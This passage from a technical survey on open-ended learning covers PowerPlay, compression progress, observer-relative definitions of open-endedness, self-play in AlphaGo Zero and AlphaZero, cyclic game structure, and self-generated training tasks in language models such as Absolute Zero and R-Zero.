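Each accepted solver can do every task in the repertoire, including one its predecessor could not. This rules out the kind of forgetting that made the learner in the first section hard to judge, but only for tasks in the repertoire. In the example, S₁ answers 0 to (0, 0) and S₂ answers 1. An observer who cared only about getting 0 for that input would consider S₂ worse than S₁, even though S₂ was accepted.

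The guarantee is weaker when the environment can change in unknown ways. PowerPlay then replays the inputs it recorded during an old task and checks that the solver still produces the same actions. A robot that had learned to open a door would pass this check even if someone had since changed the lock.

The test also does not limit how long the next task takes to find. Schmidhuber expects that inventing new tasks without forgetting old ones will become harder over time. The search is greedy, so a large supply of easy tasks may keep it from hard ones for a while. He acknowledges that practice on self-made tasks does not help with every outside task and may even slow the search for a solution. A user can steer the sequence by inserting outside tasks, but then the learner no longer generates all of its own tasks. Whether passing the test amounts to self-improvement depends on which tasks the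 observer cares about.

### Trivial tasks and compression progress

A solver with spare memory could store one arbitrary answer after another, such as 7 for question 1,001 and 3 for question 1,002. Each answer would pass the acceptance test and leave earlier ones intact, so the solver could keep expanding its repertoire without learning anything general.

Schmidhuber gives two reasons why this should not last. Once memory is full, the solver has to find shorter solutions that serve several tasks. Even before that, tasks that reuse existing code will often be easier to find than tasks that need new code. The first reason does not apply while memory can grow. The second is an expectation about the search, and the acceptance test does not enforce it.

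A later variant does penalize memory use. It adds up the solver's length and running times, subtracts a reward for each solved task, and accepts a change only if the total falls by a set amount. The reward for storing an arbitrary answer must then outweigh the storage it takes up. The designer sets the reward and so decides how much triviality to tolerate. The solver can also forget a task if the total still improves.

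A more general answer is to prefer material that the learner can learn to compress. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) argues that data are interesting to an observer while the observer is finding shorter ways to describe them. Suppose a learner sees 1,000 alternating 0s and 1s. Storing them one by one takes 1,000 bits, while the rule "write 01 five hundred times" might take 30. Finding the rule saves 970 bits, and the sequence then stops being interesting because the learner can't compress it further. A list of 1,000 coin flips takes about 1,000 bits before and after study, so it is never interesting. A learner that sought whatever it predicted worst would keep returning to the coin flips. The arbitrary answers to questions 1,001 and 1,002 are like coin flips, because neither helps to shorten the description of the other.

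A learner knows how much it has compressed something only after doing the work, but a task generator has to choose tasks beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, studied whether past progress predicts future progress. They consider the shortest program that can print the data within a given number of steps. Allowing more steps may make a shorter program possible, and they count each drop in length as a discovery. The data include what the learner has already stored, so the same object can be interesting to one learner and not to another.

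Suppose the last drop came when the search had considered models of up to m bits, and it has since reached t bits without another. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the probability of any further drop is about

2^(−(t − m)),

apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Ten more bits without progress make another discovery about 1,000 times less likely. In their analysis, the recency of the last drop matters far more than its size, whereas many existing methods go by the size.

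The forecast depends on how one weights all possible data. The formula holds whether the weighting favours short strings or the outputs of short programs, but the second weighting gives a more optimistic forecast. If the best description so far is 100 bits longer than the models already considered, the second weighting makes another drop in length about 99 times as likely as the first does, and the expected saving about 2,475 times as large. A third weighting, which also penalises long running times, predicts almost no further progress. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, predicting where a search will succeed requires assumptions about the problems.

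The theorem also gives little information about practical running times. It converts bits into steps using the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run and grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ran every program up to a certain length in three simple programming systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. The largest set, in a minimal language called Brainfuck, contained about 2.3 billion programs. In all three systems, the average remaining compression shrank as the time since the last progress grew.

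This supports using recent progress as a rule of thumb, at least for the outputs of short programs, but real subjects may behave differently. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that weather and living things offer new regularities at many levels. If so, a long record of discoveries should predict more of them. They also question whether a language model can replace such a measure, as in OMNI-EPIC, because a particular machine may not be able to learn from what a person finds worth learning. Their own measure has the opposite weakness, since a machine could make steady compression progress on material that is of no use to people.

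### Novel and learnable to an observer

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an outside observer. A system produces a sequence of artefacts, such as designs, proofs or game-playing programs, and the observer tries to predict them. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, or error, in predicting artefact number T after seeing only the first t, where t and T are points in time, not tasks. Let E be the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

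- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition requires that a less predictable artefact is always still to come for an observer who stops learning at time t. The second requires each additional artefact to make future ones easier to predict for an observer who keeps learning.

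White noise fails the novelty condition. If the artefacts are independent flips of the same coin, an observer who stops learning at time t has the same expected loss on every later flip, so later flips don't get harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels may keep surprising the observer, but it fails the learnability condition because seeing earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict later ones. A repeating sequence fails both conditions because, once the observer has recognised the cycle, the loss stays at zero and can neither rise nor fall.

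In their Go example, Hughes and colleagues treat successive versions of AlphaGo as the artefacts. AlphaGo is a program that trained by self-play and beat the best human players. Its later versions made winning moves that experts would have thought unlikely. People did better against it after studying its games, but it kept finding strategies that beat them. These observations fit the idea of the definition, but they do not measure ℓ for every t and T. Hughes and colleagues describe their learnability condition as rather strict and suggest a weaker form, in which more history may occasionally make predictions worse.

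The definition also admits sequences that few people would find interesting. Suppose each artefact is a running total of coin flips, adding 1 for heads and subtracting 1 for tails. After t flips, the best prediction for any later total is the current one, and its expected squared error at time T is T − t. This error grows with T and shrinks as t increases, so the running total is both novel and learnable. If the observer predicts the individual flips instead, the sequence is white noise and does not meet the definition. Hughes and colleagues leave what counts as interesting to the observer's choice of loss function, and that choice decides the result here. They also give a compression version of the definition, in which novelty means that descriptions get longer for an observer who has stopped learning.

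Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on what the observer knows. An oracle that knew perfect play, and judged each version of the program by its results against that play, would never find self-play novel. An average player would be surprised sooner than an expert, but would eventually be unable to learn from the program's unusual style. Hughes and colleagues suggest that reasonable observers might agree in the long run if they all came to predict approximately as Solomonoff induction does. They would then agree on what is predictable, but could still disagree about whether to predict the total or the flips.

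Open-endedness can also be temporary. AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month of training before novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it open-ended over that time horizon. They expect novelty in POET to level off once its walkers can cross every possible terrain.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) have since adopted the definition in work on AI safety. They point out in *Position* that a system's artefacts may pass a safety assessment at one time and exceed the acceptable risk later. Novelty makes this hard to foresee, because an assessor who relies on what is known at a given time will find some later artefacts harder to predict.

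### New goals and learning that never stops

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, had proposed a simpler condition. A process is open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will still produce something the observer considers new. They deliberately leave out autonomy, curiosity and other properties that researchers often include in the term.

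Their condition is easier to meet than that of Hughes and colleagues. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on always produces a number that has not appeared before, so an observer who regards each unseen number as new would have to call the program open-ended. The program is not open-ended by the 2024 definition, because anyone who has noticed the rule can predict every later number.

Sigaud and colleagues apply the idea mainly to goal-conditioned agents, which choose actions based on a goal given as input. The new items can then be goals, and the agent accumulates skills for reaching them. They argue that designers cannot write reward functions for tasks they cannot anticipate, which is a reason to let agents derive rewards from their own goals. PowerPlay similarly generates a task together with the procedure for checking it. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge that their elementary condition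 falls short of what researchers usually hope for from open-ended learning.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a problem as continual if, given a fixed environment, a fixed measure of performance and a set of available agents, the best of these agents never stop learning. This definition does not require novelty. The paper's contrasting example is Go, where an agent that has mastered the game can stop learning.

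An agent can be described as switching among a chosen set of basic behaviours, called a basis, in response to its experience. By definition, it stops learning if, from some point on, it acts like a single member of the basis forever. Suppose one of two levers pays out in each round, and the paying lever changes with probability 1/10 between rounds. The basis contains "always pull left" and "always pull right". The best agent pulls the lever that would have paid in the previous round and wins 90% of rounds, compared with about 50% for either fixed behaviour. It never settles on one lever, so by this definition it never stops learning.

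Whether the agent counts as switching between behaviours depends on the basis, much as the 2024 definition depends on the observer. If the basis also includes the rule "pull whichever lever would have been rewarded last time", the same agent has followed a single behaviour from the start. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent can be described as switching, using any of infinitely many bases.

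The lever agent also shows that an agent can learn forever without making any progress, since its win rate stays at 90%. Hughes and colleagues similarly note that a continual learner could cycle through the same strategies without producing anything new.

| Framework | What it fixes in advance | What can change | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPlay | Possible tasks and solvers, search method, acceptance test | The repertoire and the solver | Each new solver does one more task and forgets none |
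| Hughes and colleagues | The observer's loss function and way of learning | The artefacts | They stay novel and learnable |
| Sigaud and colleagues | What the observer considers new | The items produced, such as goals | Something new is always still to come |
| Abel and colleagues | Environment, performance measure, available agents, basis | The agent's behaviour | The best agents never settle |

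Only Abel and colleagues include a fixed measure of performance comparable to J(A, μ), and their measure has an upper bound. The two definitions that rely on an observer do not require any score to rise, so a running total of coin flips can satisfy one of them without solving any problem. The number of tasks PowerPlay has solved does rise, but it counts only tasks that PowerPlay chose, unless a user adds others.

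## Self-play in board games: a fixed objective and a changing opponent

The rules of a board game determine who wins, and they do not change as the players improve. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself. DeepMind (2017), an AI company, called it arguably the strongest Go player in history. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Both programs generated all their own training games, yet they beat opponents that had played no part in their training.

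### How AlphaGo Zero learns

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a five-step loop built around one neural network. Given a board position and the moves leading up to it, the network produces a probability p for each possible next move. It also estimates the result for the player to move as a value v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's settings are random at first, so the first games are random too.

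1. **Search.** In each position, the program looks ahead along 1,600 simulated lines of play, using p and v as a guide. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π.
2. **Play.** The program chooses moves for both sides from π until the game ends.
3. **Label.** The rules determine the winner. Each position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
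4. **Train.** Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. **Replace.** After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it generates the next games.

The method in step 1 is called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

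Q + k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N),

where Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times simulations have tried it, and k is a constant. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program adds this value to the averages for the moves that led there.

Suppose k is 1 and the search has tried move A 14 times and move B twice. Move A has an average result of 0.3 and a network probability of 0.6, so its total is 0.46. Move B has an average of 0.1 and a probability of 0.4, but its total is 0.63 because the search has rarely tried it. The next simulation therefore tries B.

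Training in step 4 minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖w‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third, scaled by a constant c, keeps the network's weights, w, small. Suppose a position has two legal moves. The network gives each a probability of 0.5 and predicts a result of 0.2, but the search gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the player wins. The first two terms are 0.64 and 0.69, which total 1.33. If training moves the network's probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3 and its prediction to 0.4, the total falls to 0.89.

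The search is the improvement step because it usually finds better moves than the network would choose without looking ahead. In a tournament among Go programs, the fully trained network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 when it used search. Training teaches the network to reproduce some of the search's results without searching, so the next search starts from better guesses.

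The search still relies on the network's own estimates of who is winning, so a wrong estimate can lead to a bad move. The label z corrects such errors because it comes from the finished game. An early network might overrate a position that loses, but training on those lost games will then lower its estimate.

### The matches

In 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero drops step 5, so the latest network always generates the games. It also allows for draws and uses 800 simulations per move in training. The table gives the main results from both papers.

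| Program | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Result in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 wins |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 wins, 11 losses |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
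| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 60 wins, 40 losses |

AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016. AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online, used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero but started by learning from human games. Stockfish was a champion chess program, and Elmo was a champion shogi program.

The short training times depended on a great deal of hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed about five years to do the same work as they did in nine hours of chess training.

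The first chess match allowed one minute per move. The published version, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reports a longer match with three hours per game, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six. It also won a match against a version of Stockfish with a strong book of prepared openings. In Go, AlphaZero now trained for 13 days and won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

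*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. This description fits the training method better than any one trained player, since a separate network learned each game.

### What changes and what stays fixed

In self-play, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. The two sides are evenly matched, so in a game without draws each wins about half the time. The learnability score p(1 − p), where p is the learner's win rate, is highest at one half. No teacher has to measure the learner's skill or choose a level for it.

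Self-play also changes the positions a learner trains on. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero's games centred on capturing stones, as a human beginner's do. After 70 hours, they involved several connected battles across the board. The network trained on positions from its latest 500,000 games, so its training distribution changed with its style of play.

The board, the legal moves and the definition of winning stayed fixed, as did the search method and network architecture, which the designers chose. AlphaGo Zero's built-in knowledge included the rules, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, because it does not hold in chess or shogi.

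The 100–0 result is therefore a gain and not a redefinition. AlphaGo Lee was the same opponent throughout, and a win meant nearly the same thing in training as in the match. (Training used a scoring rule that can settle unfinished games, while the matches used Chinese rules.)

Rules and computation were enough because the rules contain all the information the learner needs. They determine which position follows each move, so the program can look ahead without a person or a physical experiment. They also end every game of Go within a set number of moves, 722 in AlphaGo Zero's case, and the program can then score the game correctly with very little computation. A computer with unlimited time could work out perfect play from the rules alone. Self-play makes more of the rules' consequences usable by a machine with limited time, without adding information to the rules.

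Training on human games produced a weaker player than self-play did. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of expert players. It predicted these moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player beat it within a day of starting to train.

The rules also limit what self-play can achieve. Many experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If so, no amount of self-play can produce a program that beats a perfect opponent.

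### Ratings that rise in a circle

The progress of a self-play program usually appears as a rising Elo rating. The Elo model gives player A a probability of

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

of beating player B, where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A player who wins 75% of games has odds of three to one, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points.

Suppose three programs form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper, and Rock beats Scissors, each in 75% of games. A learner that trains only to beat its predecessor could move through them in order. The table rates each generation by adding 191 points to the previous generation's rating.

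| Generation | Program | Win rate against predecessor | Chained rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | – | 0 |
| 2 | Paper | 75% | 191 |
| 3 | Scissors | 75% | 382 |
| 4 | Rock | 75% | 573 |

The fourth program is identical to the first but has a rating 573 points higher. By the Elo formula, it should beat the first in 96% of games, but it would win half. The error comes from comparing only neighbouring generations. If all three programs played one another equally often, each would win half its games, and their ratings would be equal.

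AlphaGo Zero's replacement test has the same weakness. Winning 55% of games corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points, and a learner that cycled through the same strategies could pass the test every time. Other evidence suggests this did not happen. Silver and colleagues saw smooth progress without oscillations, and AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, which was not one of its own earlier versions.

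Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that, under mild conditions, any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each player has a single strength, and the result depends only on the difference between the two players' strengths. In a purely cyclic game, each player's wins against some opponents are balanced by losses to others, so every player's average result is zero. Self-play assumes that a player who beats the latest opponent will also beat the earlier ones, which is true in a transitive game but can fail when the game has a cyclic part.

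Their simplest cyclic example is the disc game. Each player is a point in a disc of radius 1, and v = (v₁, v₂) scores v₁w₂ − v₂w₁ against w = (w₁, w₂). A learner that starts at (1, 0) and always moves to the best reply to its current position goes to (0, −1), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and then (1, 0) again. Each new position beats the previous one by 1, the largest possible margin, yet after four moves the learner is back where it started. It never visits the centre, (0, 0), which ties with every opponent and is the only player that nobody can beat.

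Keeping old opponents to train against may not be enough to produce general progress. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, distinguish progress against current opponents, against earlier ones and against all possible ones. They describe an earlier experiment in which predator and prey robots each evolved against an archive of past opponents. The robots improved against the archive but were less effective overall than robots that had evolved without one, perhaps because they had adapted too closely to the archived opponents.

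Simione and Nolfi instead trained ten robots at a time against ten opponents from a population of 80. They then tested the trained robots against all 80 opponents and discarded any robots that had improved only against the ten. The other 70 opponents were used like a held-out test set. They report that this method produced long-term progress against opponents in general, including ones from later generations.

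### Training against a population

Balduzzi and colleagues studied methods that train against a mixture of opponents and keep every player they produce. One such method, the Nash response, finds the mixture of current players that no current player can beat on average. It then trains a new player to beat that mixture and adds it to the population.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, if the population contains only Rock, the method adds Paper. Paper is then the best of the two, so the method adds Scissors next. With all three, the mixture uses each a third of the time, and no program in the cycle beats it on average, so the method stops. Simple self-play would continue around the cycle.

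When training stops, the population may still have much to learn about exploiting weak opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, the rectified Nash response. It trains each player in the mixture only against opponents that it already beats or ties with, which develops each player's distinctive strengths. They compared the methods on two games about dividing limited resources, giving each method the same number of training calls. The rectified method did best, and the final player from ordinary self-play did worst.

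Part of that gap came from comparing a single player with a population. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every player from the self-play run, self-play slightly outperformed the plain Nash response in one game but still came last in the other.

Two populations of players can be compared by letting each choose its best mixture of players against the other and recording the expected result. In cyclic games, a single player's strength has no clear meaning, so this measure is used instead. The measure is still fixed before training, so a higher score can count as a gain, but it does not show that any individual player has improved.

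### Why simple self-play worked in Go

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In the paper's construction, each player uses its first stones to signal which strategy it is following. With 180 points on its own half of the board, it can place the stones in enough different orders to send about 1,000 bits. Once the players have identified each other's strategies, a prearranged list determines which of them loses on purpose. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the strategies.

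Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that cycles in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A occur mostly at middling levels of strength, with far fewer among the best strategies. They compare this structure to a spinning top, with strength as height and the variety of cycles as width. A learner that starts out strong enough needs little protection against getting caught in these cycles. Search and a suitable network can make it that strong, which may be why AlphaZero succeeded without a varied population of opponents.

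At lower levels of play, a population of opponents helps. Suppose strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If the population contains a whole layer, a newcomer that beats all its members must come from a higher layer, because a strategy from the same layer would have to beat itself and one from a lower layer would lose. In the example, Paper beats a population of only Rock, but none of the three programs beats a population of all three.

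To test this, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 strategies for each of several games, using search programs of different strengths, including some set up to lose. They started with a population of weak strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled among strategies. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, nearly all runs reached the best strategies. A population of one was enough in a purely transitive game, but no population was large enough in the disc game.

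The critical size is hard to know in advance, because finding it exactly would require searching the entire game, which would be enough to solve it. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) estimated the critical size from online chess games and found that groups of similarly strong strategies were never much larger than 50. A population of about 50 would therefore cover the styles at any one level in that sample, though programs may play in styles that people on chess sites do not.

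DeepMind deliberately trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, with a population of players. This league included exploiters, whose task was to find weaknesses in the other players.

### Positions that strong players avoid

Even without cycles, a learner may rarely reach the positions that would expose its mistakes. In *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution*, Benford and Lehre (2025) analysed an n-stage game where this happens. At each stage, the challenger picks one of two positions, and the responder has one correct reply to each. A wrong reply swaps the roles. The player who is the responder after the last stage wins, so perfect play requires a correct reply in all 2n positions, although a single game visits only n of them.

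A learner that plays only random opponents learns little about the early stages. Suppose it makes a mistake with 20 stages left but plays perfectly afterwards. It loses only if the opponent answers correctly in all 20, a chance of about one in a million. A strong opponent would exploit the mistake almost every time, but if that opponent always picks the first of the two positions, the learner never finds out that it mishandles the second. Benford and Lehre proved that training against random opponents alone takes exponential time, while a population method that keeps its players varied needs only slightly more than n² games.

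AlphaGo Zero added random noise to its move probabilities to vary its games, and AlphaZero beat Stockfish from each of the 12 most common human openings. Both facts suggest that self-play covered a wide range of ordinary positions. But Benford and Lehre note that self-play programs often do poorly against opponents who play very differently from those they trained against.

Go programs have shown such weaknesses. Starting in 2022, researchers trained attackers against a fixed copy of KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly by self-play. The attackers won most of their games without playing Go well in general. The best-known attack leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo does not detect the danger in time. Human players have copied this attack. In tests published in 2024, several defences, including extra training on such positions,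 stopped known attacks, but new attackers trained against the defended programs still beat them.

KataGo keeps its gains against ordinary opponents, but these attacks show that the evaluation distribution depends on the choice of opponents as well as on the fixed rules. A program can be superhuman against the players it normally meets and still have a poor guarantee, meaning the worst-case score that Wolpert and Macready used.

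### Without a fixed win condition

AlphaZero is strong evidence that a learner can generate its own training data and improve far beyond human examples, at least when success has a fixed definition that a program can check with little computation. It does not show that the same method would work for writing poetry or choosing a public policy, where no fixed rule determines success.

Two programs could compete at writing poems, but something would have to judge the results. If the judge is a fixed program, the competitors will learn to write whatever it scores highly, including bad poems that it overrates. If the judge changes with the competitors, each poem may beat the last without the poems improving overall, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Search would also be less reliable, because looking ahead would require predicting how readers respond, and errors in those predictions could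 make a worse poem look better.

A program can master a well-defined task and still fail at a slightly different one. DeepMind acknowledged in its 2018 account of AlphaZero that this often happens to very highly skilled systems.

Mathematics falls between Go and poetry in how well it suits self-play. A proof checker can test a proof as definitively as the rules of Go determine a winner, but it does not provide an opponent of equal strength or a way to choose which theorem is worth proving next.

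## Language models that write their own training tasks

A language model can write its own practice problems because it has seen many similar ones in pretraining (its initial training on a large body of text). Two systems from 2025 used this ability for self-play, in which a proposer writes tasks and a solver attempts them. Absolute Zero uses small programs as tasks and runs them to get the right answers. R-Zero uses math questions and treats the solver's most common answer as correct. Both systems raised scores on human-written benchmarks. In later tests, such loops often stopped improving after a few rounds, and researchers disagree about whether the early gains are new abilities or ones the model already had from pretraining.

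### One round of Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model in both roles. Each task consists of a program p, an input i and the output o that p returns for i. A round has four steps.

1. **Propose.** The model sees six of its earlier tasks, with an instruction to write something different, and writes a Python program and an input.
2. **Run.** A Python interpreter runs the program. The system discards the task if the program fails, uses a forbidden module such as the clock, or returns different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes the correct answer, and the system stores the task.
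3. **Solve.** The same model sees the task with one part hidden and tries to work out that part without running any code.
4. **Reward.** Python checks the answer, and the model learns from its results in both roles.

One of Zhao and colleagues' example programs replaces each number in a list (0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 1, 3 becomes 0, and 4 stays 4) and adds up the results. For the list [1, 2, 3], it returns 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Hiding the program, the list, or the returned value gives the three types of task.

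- **Deduction:** given the program and [1, 2, 3], predict the output, 4.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 4, find an input that produces it. The list [4] is as good an answer as [1, 2, 3], because Python only checks that the program returns 4.
- **Induction:** given pairs such as [0] → 2 and [4, 1] → 7 and a short description, write the program. The solver sees half of the pairs, and its program must also work on the other half, so listing the visible answers is not enough.

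For induction, the proposer starts from a stored program and writes only the new inputs and the description.

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds in eight attempts. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Otherwise it is 1 − r, where r is the share of successes, so two successes in eight give a reward of 0.75. The solver gets 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format.

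A single success in eight earns the proposer the most, 0.875, but aiming for such tasks is risky. If the solver has a probability q of solving a task on each attempt, the proposer's expected reward is

(1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸,

where the second term accounts for the times when all eight attempts fail. A task with q = 0.05 earns only about 0.29 on average, because all eight attempts fail two times in three. The expected reward peaks at about 0.65, when q is close to 0.26. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about one time in four, which are harder than those favoured by the learnability score p(1 − p).

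Training maximises the expected value of r_propose + λ · r_solve, where λ sets how much solving counts relative to proposing. Both rewards come from tasks the model wrote, so evidence that it has improved has to come from tasks it did not write.

### Results on outside benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues used three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average. Their main starting points were Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and a version of it specialised for code. The last three rows show models that other groups trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that people had selected.

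| Model | Selected tasks | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| The same, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same, after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

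The benchmarks were the same before and after training, so the higher scores reflect improvement rather than a change in the tests. Mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points even though the model practised only on code.

The claim to have beaten models trained on human tasks is less secure. Absolute Zero's record score of 50.4 came from the coding model, whereas Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from that same model, Absolute Zero scored 46.8 and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 48.6. The ranking also depends on the equal weights, since Open-Reasoner-Zero would lead if mathematics counted for more than about 71% of the total.

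Larger models gained more. The overall scores of coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. The score of Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from another family, rose only from 16.0 to 19.2, compared with 20.5 after training on mathematics problems that people had selected.

Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded the model only for solving tasks, not for writing them, the ordinary 7B model still scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. Not showing the proposer its earlier tasks had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.8. Using only deduction tasks lowered it to 43.3.

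"Zero data" means the loop uses no human-written tasks or answers, but it starts from a model pretrained on human text and code, which can already write a Python function and roughly judge what makes a puzzle hard. People also wrote the interpreter, the templates for the three task types and the reward rules. The only seed task was a function that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say the model could have started without it. When they started with programs from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises, coding scores were higher at first but levelled off at about the same point.

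### Majority votes as answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the interpreter. Their proposer writes mathematics questions, the solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the label for training. The proposer's reward is

1 − 2 |a − 1/2|,

where a is the share of answers that agree with the label, minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree.

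Suppose the solver answers a question ten times and gives 12 five times, 15 three times and 9 twice. The label is 12, a is 0.5, and the proposer gets the maximum reward of 1. If the right answer is 15, training rewards the five answers of 12 and discourages the three correct ones. Absolute Zero's interpreter would have detected the error, but a vote measures only how consistent the solver is. R-Zero also trains only on questions where agreement is close to one half. This avoids questions that are too easy or too hard, but the majority answer is less reliable on these questions than on ones where nearly all the answers agree.

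The votes were good enough to improve the models at first. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning tests. After three rounds, general reasoning scores had risen by 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.65 points for OctoThinker-3B.

*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that R-Zero's mathematics average with Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 by the fifth. If that average is comparable with the one Huang and colleagues reported, the model started at about 42.6 and had lost nearly all of its 6.5-point gain.

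In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4, then stayed roughly level until it began to decline in round 9. To look for an early warning, they trained a small language model on the tasks and answers from one round and measured how much worse it predicted those from the next. The difference reached zero in round 3, one round before the peak. Common measures of variety and reward gave no such warning.

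Wang and colleagues' measure detects when a loop has begun to repeat itself, but not whether new material is worth learning. In theory, it equals the divergence between the two rounds' distributions plus the change in entropy (randomness), so a round of random text would also score highly. They use it to give new material more weight and to stop training once the measure has stayed low for two rounds, which preserves the model's gains but does not add to them.

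### Why the loops stall

Repetitive questions are one likely cause of R-Zero's early fall. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the variety of R-Zero's questions stagnates early, around when the solver levels off. Standard measures based on wording miss this, because a proposer can reword a question without changing the reasoning it requires. *R-Diverse* reports that its variant of the loop kept improving for all five rounds, reaching 52.6 with the 4B model. Five rounds are too few to rule out a later plateau, but they show that R-Zero's early fall was avoidable.

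Absolute Zero also loses variety, even though its answers are correct. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained coding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters with this method and found that the entropy of the models' outputs fell during training, so the models increasingly gave the same kinds of response. Entropy stayed higher in a version that did not train the proposer.

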